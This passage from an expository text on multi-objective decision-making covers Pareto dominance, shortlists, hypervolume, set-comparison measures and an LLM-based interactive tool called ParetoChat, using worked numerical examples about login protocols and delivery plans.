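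The same technique works for disagreement about probabilities. In *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020) study how a government should divide research money among five low-carbon energy technologies. Three large studies had asked experts how funding would affect the technologies' cost and performance, and the answers conflicted. Baker and colleagues count one portfolio of investments as better than another only if it is better under every plausible set of beliefs. Their shortlist contains every portfolio that is best under some weighting of the beliefs but, as with C, may also contain portfolios that are not best under any weighting.

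A government with a shortlist of investment portfolios can immediately make the investments that appear in all of them, because any portfolio that leaves one out is dominated. It can likewise reject investments that appear in none of them. The same reasoning applies to protocols made up of parts. If every login procedure on a designer's shortlist limits the number of password attempts, she can build that part now and decide on the rest later.

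### Minimum levels and approximate frontiers

A decision-maker can also set a minimum for each value, as the distance-bounding study did for one kind of fraud. Requiring at least 2 on both values excludes A and B and leaves C and D, and C dominates D. She needs no weights, but she has to believe that no gain on one value could make up for falling below the minimum on the other. If she isn't sure that 2 is the right level, she should work out how much she gives up by imposing it. Here she gives up 5 points on one value, since A and B each offer 10 where C offers 5. A minimum can also be too strict. For example, none of these protocols scores at least 6 on both values.

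If the frontier has thousands of protocols, many are probably close to one another, and the designer can keep a few representatives. Suppose there are two values, each scored from 1 to 1,000, and she is willing to lose up to a tenth on either. She divides the first value's scale into bands in which the top is 1.1 times the bottom, and keeps the protocol with the highest second score in each band. Seventy-three bands cover the scale, so she keeps at most 73 protocols. For every protocol she discards, she has kept one that is at least as good on the second value and at most about 9% lower on the first. So whether she ranks protocols by a weighted sum or by the lower of their two scores, the best one she kept scores at least about 91% as high as the best on the full frontier.

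This method becomes much less useful with more values. The designer has to make bands for every value but one, which gives up to 5,329 combinations for three values and about 11 trillion for eight. The method also assumes that a loss of a tenth matters equally little everywhere on the scale. If a login has to reach 500 on security to pass an audit, a version that scores 460 is a poor substitute for one that scores 505, so the designer should exclude versions that score below 500 before she forms the bands.

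### Fairness between values

Decision-makers who want a balanced protocol, but don't want to rank protocols by their lowest scores alone, can use Lorenz dominance, a test economists use to compare incomes. In the version that also accounts for totals, they sort each protocol's scores from lowest to highest, replace them with running totals, and apply the Pareto test to those totals. For two values, the running totals are the lower score and the sum of both scores.

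| Protocol | Scores | Lowest score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | 1 | 11 |
| B | (1, 10) | 1 | 11 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 10 |
| D | (4, 4) | 4 | 8 |

C still beats D, but it remains unranked against A and B because its sum is lower than theirs. If A scored 8 on the first value instead of 10, its sum would be 9 and C would beat it. The test keeps every ranking that Pareto dominance gives and adds more.

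When neither protocol dominates, we can sometimes still compare them by adding two assumptions to Pareto dominance. The first is that swapping a protocol's two scores makes no difference, so two protocols with the same scores in reverse are equally good. The second is that moving a point from the higher score to the lower one, without reversing their order, never makes a protocol worse. Under these assumptions, one protocol is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on every weighted sum that gives the lower score at least as much weight as the higher one, whichever value the lower score belongs to.

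Like the impartiality condition in *Measure of Morality*, these assumptions are better suited to comparisons across people than across values. A decision-maker who can say that a point of security is worth the same as a point of ease of use already knows how to weight the two. The test is most useful when the entries are results for different groups of users, or for one value in several equally important circumstances.

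### Interactive methods

Many people find it easier to react to an example than to state weights in advance. Interactive methods propose a protocol, ask for a reaction, and use it to find the next one. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, reviews the main methods, which differ in what the decision-maker has to supply:

| Method | What the decision-maker supplies |
|---|---|
| Zionts–Wallenius | preferences between pairs of options, from which the method infers weights |
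| STEM | values that she is willing to relax after seeing a compromise |
| Interactive weighted Chebyshev | her favourite from a sample, around which the method takes the next sample |
| Reference point | target levels for the values |
| NIMBUS | for each value, whether it should improve, stay the same or may get worse |
| NAUTILUS | directions for moving from a poor starting point towards the frontier |

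The Zionts–Wallenius method assumes that the decision-maker's preferences fit a weighted sum, but her answers can contradict this. If she prefers protocol C to A, the weight on the first value has to be below 4/9. If she also prefers C to B, it has to be above 5/9. No weight meets both conditions, so she needs a method with a different rule, such as one based on Chebyshev distance or target levels.

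ParetoChat lets the decision-maker state her wishes in ordinary language. A language model translates each request into an aggregator that an optimisation program can use. The program finds the best option for that aggregator, and the language model then presents the result and explains how it interpreted the request. In Ceyhan's example, a user chooses among 14 delivery plans with different costs and delivery times:

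| Request | Translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| balance both objectives | equal weights | €9,000 and 36 minutes |
| get the delivery time to around 30 minutes | a target of 30 minutes | €25,000 and 34 minutes |
| find something in between | equal weights, with limits taken from the first two results | €14,000 and 35 minutes |

If the limits in the last request set a best allowed level on a value as well as a worst, they can exclude a protocol that dominates the winner. Ceyhan accepts this drawback so that users can ask for something "between" two options, and suggests that they also ask whether any protocol dominates the result.

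To test the system, Ceyhan had another language-model agent play the decision-maker. A hidden formula gave a value to each option that the agent saw, and the agent had to find the best option without knowing the formula. Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with NIMBUS and a reference-point method on two kinds of problem: choosing items to fit a weight limit, and covering a set of elements with non-overlapping groups. With a curved formula, which penalises large shortfalls from the ideal more than small ones, 30 runs of each gave these results:

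| Problem | ParetoChat: options seen, runs that found the best | NIMBUS | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items, 2 values | 6.6, 9 runs | 18.8, 15 runs | 15.0, 16 runs |
| Items, 3 values | 6.6, 1 run | 20.9, 0 runs | 25.0, 4 runs |
| Items, 4 values | 5.4, 1 run | 15.7, 2 runs | 21.5, 9 runs |
| Groups, 2 values | 5.7, 18 runs | 10.6, 21 runs | 8.7, 27 runs |

ParetoChat showed the agent far fewer options and found the best one in 29 of the 120 runs, compared with 38 for NIMBUS and 56 for the reference-point method. Its misses were fairly small: on average, its final choice fell short of the best by at most 3.4% of the difference between the best and worst options on the frontier. When the hidden formula was a weighted sum, the three methods were closer, with 41, 42 and 47 successes. Telling the agent to make at least 15 attempts raised ParetoChat's successes on the three-value problem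 with that formula from 1 to 9.

The experiment shows how well each method finds the top of a ranking that already exists, but not how well it helps someone whose preferences are incomplete. Ceyhan acknowledges that real preferences may be incomplete and may change as people learn what is possible. One language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, played both sides of the conversation, so people may find ParetoChat harder or easier to talk to than the agent did.

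Ceyhan also used ParetoChat at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, on past data about assigning orders to couriers. In one city, with 349 orders and 284 couriers, a user first asked for a balance, then for the shortest delivery delays, then the shortest trips to pick up orders, and finally something between the last two. The last request produced an assignment with 177 minutes of total delivery delay (between the extremes of 144 and 368) and 329 minutes of pickup trips (between 286 and 381). The company's software accepts only weighted sums and lexicographic orders, so a request for something in between can succeed only if a suitable option is supported. A user who asked the same software for something between A and B would always get A or B and might wrongly conclude that C didn't exist.

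### Protocols with adjustable settings

Many protocols have several settings, each with its own value vector. Suppose one login system can run as either A or B, and a rival always runs as C. The designer has to compare the set {A, B} with {C}, perhaps before anyone knows which setting the website will need.

Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, extend dominance to sets for a similar purpose, comparing computer programs that each return a set of approximately Pareto-optimal solutions. Their main relations, with higher scores as better, are:

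- S weakly dominates T if, for every vector in T, some vector in S is at least as good on every value.
- S is better than T if S weakly dominates T but T does not weakly dominate S.
- S dominates T if, for every vector in T, some vector in S dominates it.

For example, {C} dominates {D}. The set {A, B, C} is better than {A, B} because it contains everything in {A, B} plus C, but it doesn't dominate {A, B} because nothing in it dominates A. The sets {A, B} and {C} are unranked. If the system with settings A and B could also choose between them by tossing a coin, it would offer the mixture M, with average scores of (5.5, 5.5). The system would then be better than {C} when compared by average scores.

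These definitions imply that an extra setting never makes a protocol worse, which is true if the designer, or someone with the same aims, picks the setting. But an extra setting can do harm if an opponent can influence the choice. For example, attackers have sometimes forced two computers to fall back on an old, weak version of an encryption protocol that both still supported. Removing that version would have made the computers safer.

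### Hypervolume

When two sets are unranked, researchers often compare their hypervolumes. For two values, a set's hypervolume is the area it dominates, measured from a reference point, and the choice of that point can change which set ranks higher. Suppose A scores (10, 1), B scores (1, 10) and C scores (5, 5). From (0, 0), A and B each dominate an area of 10, with an overlap of 1, so {A, B} has a hypervolume of 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. {C} ranks higher, with 5 × 5 = 25. From (−10, −10), {A, B} ranks higher, with 220 + 220 − 121 = 319 against 15 × 15 = 225 for {C}.

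| Reference point | Area of {A, B} | Area of {C} |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | 9 |
| (0, 0) | 19 | 25 |
| (−0.6, −0.6) | 31.36 | 31.36 |
| (−10, −10) | 319 | 225 |

A distant reference point favours sets that contain a very high score on each value, even if no single vector scores very high on both. A reference point close to the scores favours balanced vectors. At (2, 2), A and B add nothing to the hypervolume because each has a score below 2, so the reference point also acts as a minimum requirement. For a single protocol measured from (0, 0), the hypervolume is the product of its scores. As with the product, changing a value's units therefore doesn't affect how protocols rank, but moving its zero point can.

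Hypervolume respects dominance as long as the reference point is below all the scores on every value. If S is better than T, then S contains a vector that nothing in T matches, so S covers all the area that T covers and some that T doesn't. The converse fails, since {C} has a larger area than {A, B} from (0, 0) but isn't better. A larger hypervolume for S proves only that T is not better than S. Zitzler and colleagues knew of no other measure that gives each set a single number and can show this whenever one set is better than another.

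Several other popular measures fail even this test. Counting the vectors in each set ranks {(4, 3), (3, 4)} above {C}, although C dominates both vectors. Measures of a set's spread can produce the same error. Another measure is the average distance from a set's members to the nearest point on the true frontier. It gives {C} a perfect score of 0 and {C, (9, 1)} a worse score of 0.5, although the larger set contains C and adds another option.

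### The limits of a single number

Could a better measure, or several measures together, reveal exactly when one set is better than another? Zitzler and colleagues prove that no finite list of numbers, each computed from one set alone, can do this if there are at least two values and the scores can be any real numbers. The main idea is a count of infinities:

1. Take a sloping line of vectors along which one score rises as the other falls, so that all of them are unranked. Any collection of vectors from this line is a possible set.
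2. There are more such collections than there are real numbers, even if we consider only collections with at least two members. Lists of, say, five real numbers are no more numerous than the real numbers themselves. So two different collections, S and T, must get the same list.
3. One of them, say S, has a member *z* that T lacks. S is better than {*z*}, because it contains *z* and something else. T is not better than {*z*}, because *z* is unranked against everything in T.
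4. Since S and T have the same list, any method that uses only the lists must give the same answer for both comparisons, and one of the answers is wrong.

The proof depends on sets of unlimited size. If every set has at most 100 members, for example, a single number can in principle encode all of a set's scores by interleaving their digits, and a computer can decode these numbers to compare the sets. But such a number isn't very informative to people, because its size doesn't show how good the set is. Zitzler and colleagues therefore add a more practical result. To ensure that one vector is at least as good as another on every value exactly when none of its measures is lower, we need at least as many measures as values. This holds even if each set has only one member, so eight values need at least eight measures.

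Measures that compare two sets directly don't have this limit. One example is the epsilon indicator, which Zitzler and colleagues recommend. Its additive form is the smallest amount we would have to add to every score in S for S to weakly dominate T. If that amount is zero or negative, S already weakly dominates T.

| S | T | Amount S needs to match T | Amount T needs to match S | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
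| {C} | {D} | −1 | 1 | {C} is better |
| {A, B, C} | {A, B} | 0 | 4 | {A, B, C} is better |
| {A, B} | {C} | 4 | 5 | unranked |

The two numbers show whether one set is better and by how much. They also measure how well a shortlist represents a frontier. For example, {A, B} comes within 4 points of matching {A, B, C}. The drawbacks are that a point must mean something similar on every value, and that the number of comparisons grows quickly, so ten sets need 90 numbers instead of 10. A multiplicative version uses a factor instead of an added amount, which removes the dependence on units but requires positive scores.

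Choosing between two unranked sets requires an assumption about how someone will use them. Zitzler, Thiele and Bader, in *On Set-Based Multiobjective Optimization*, therefore begin with how to formalise what kind of set is wanted, before turning to how to search for it and compare the results. Suppose the website's owner will choose the setting by a weighted sum, and every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best total from {A, B} then averages 7.75, while {C} always gives 5. If the owner will instead judge each setting by its lowest score, the best result from {A, B} is 1, while {C} still gives 5.
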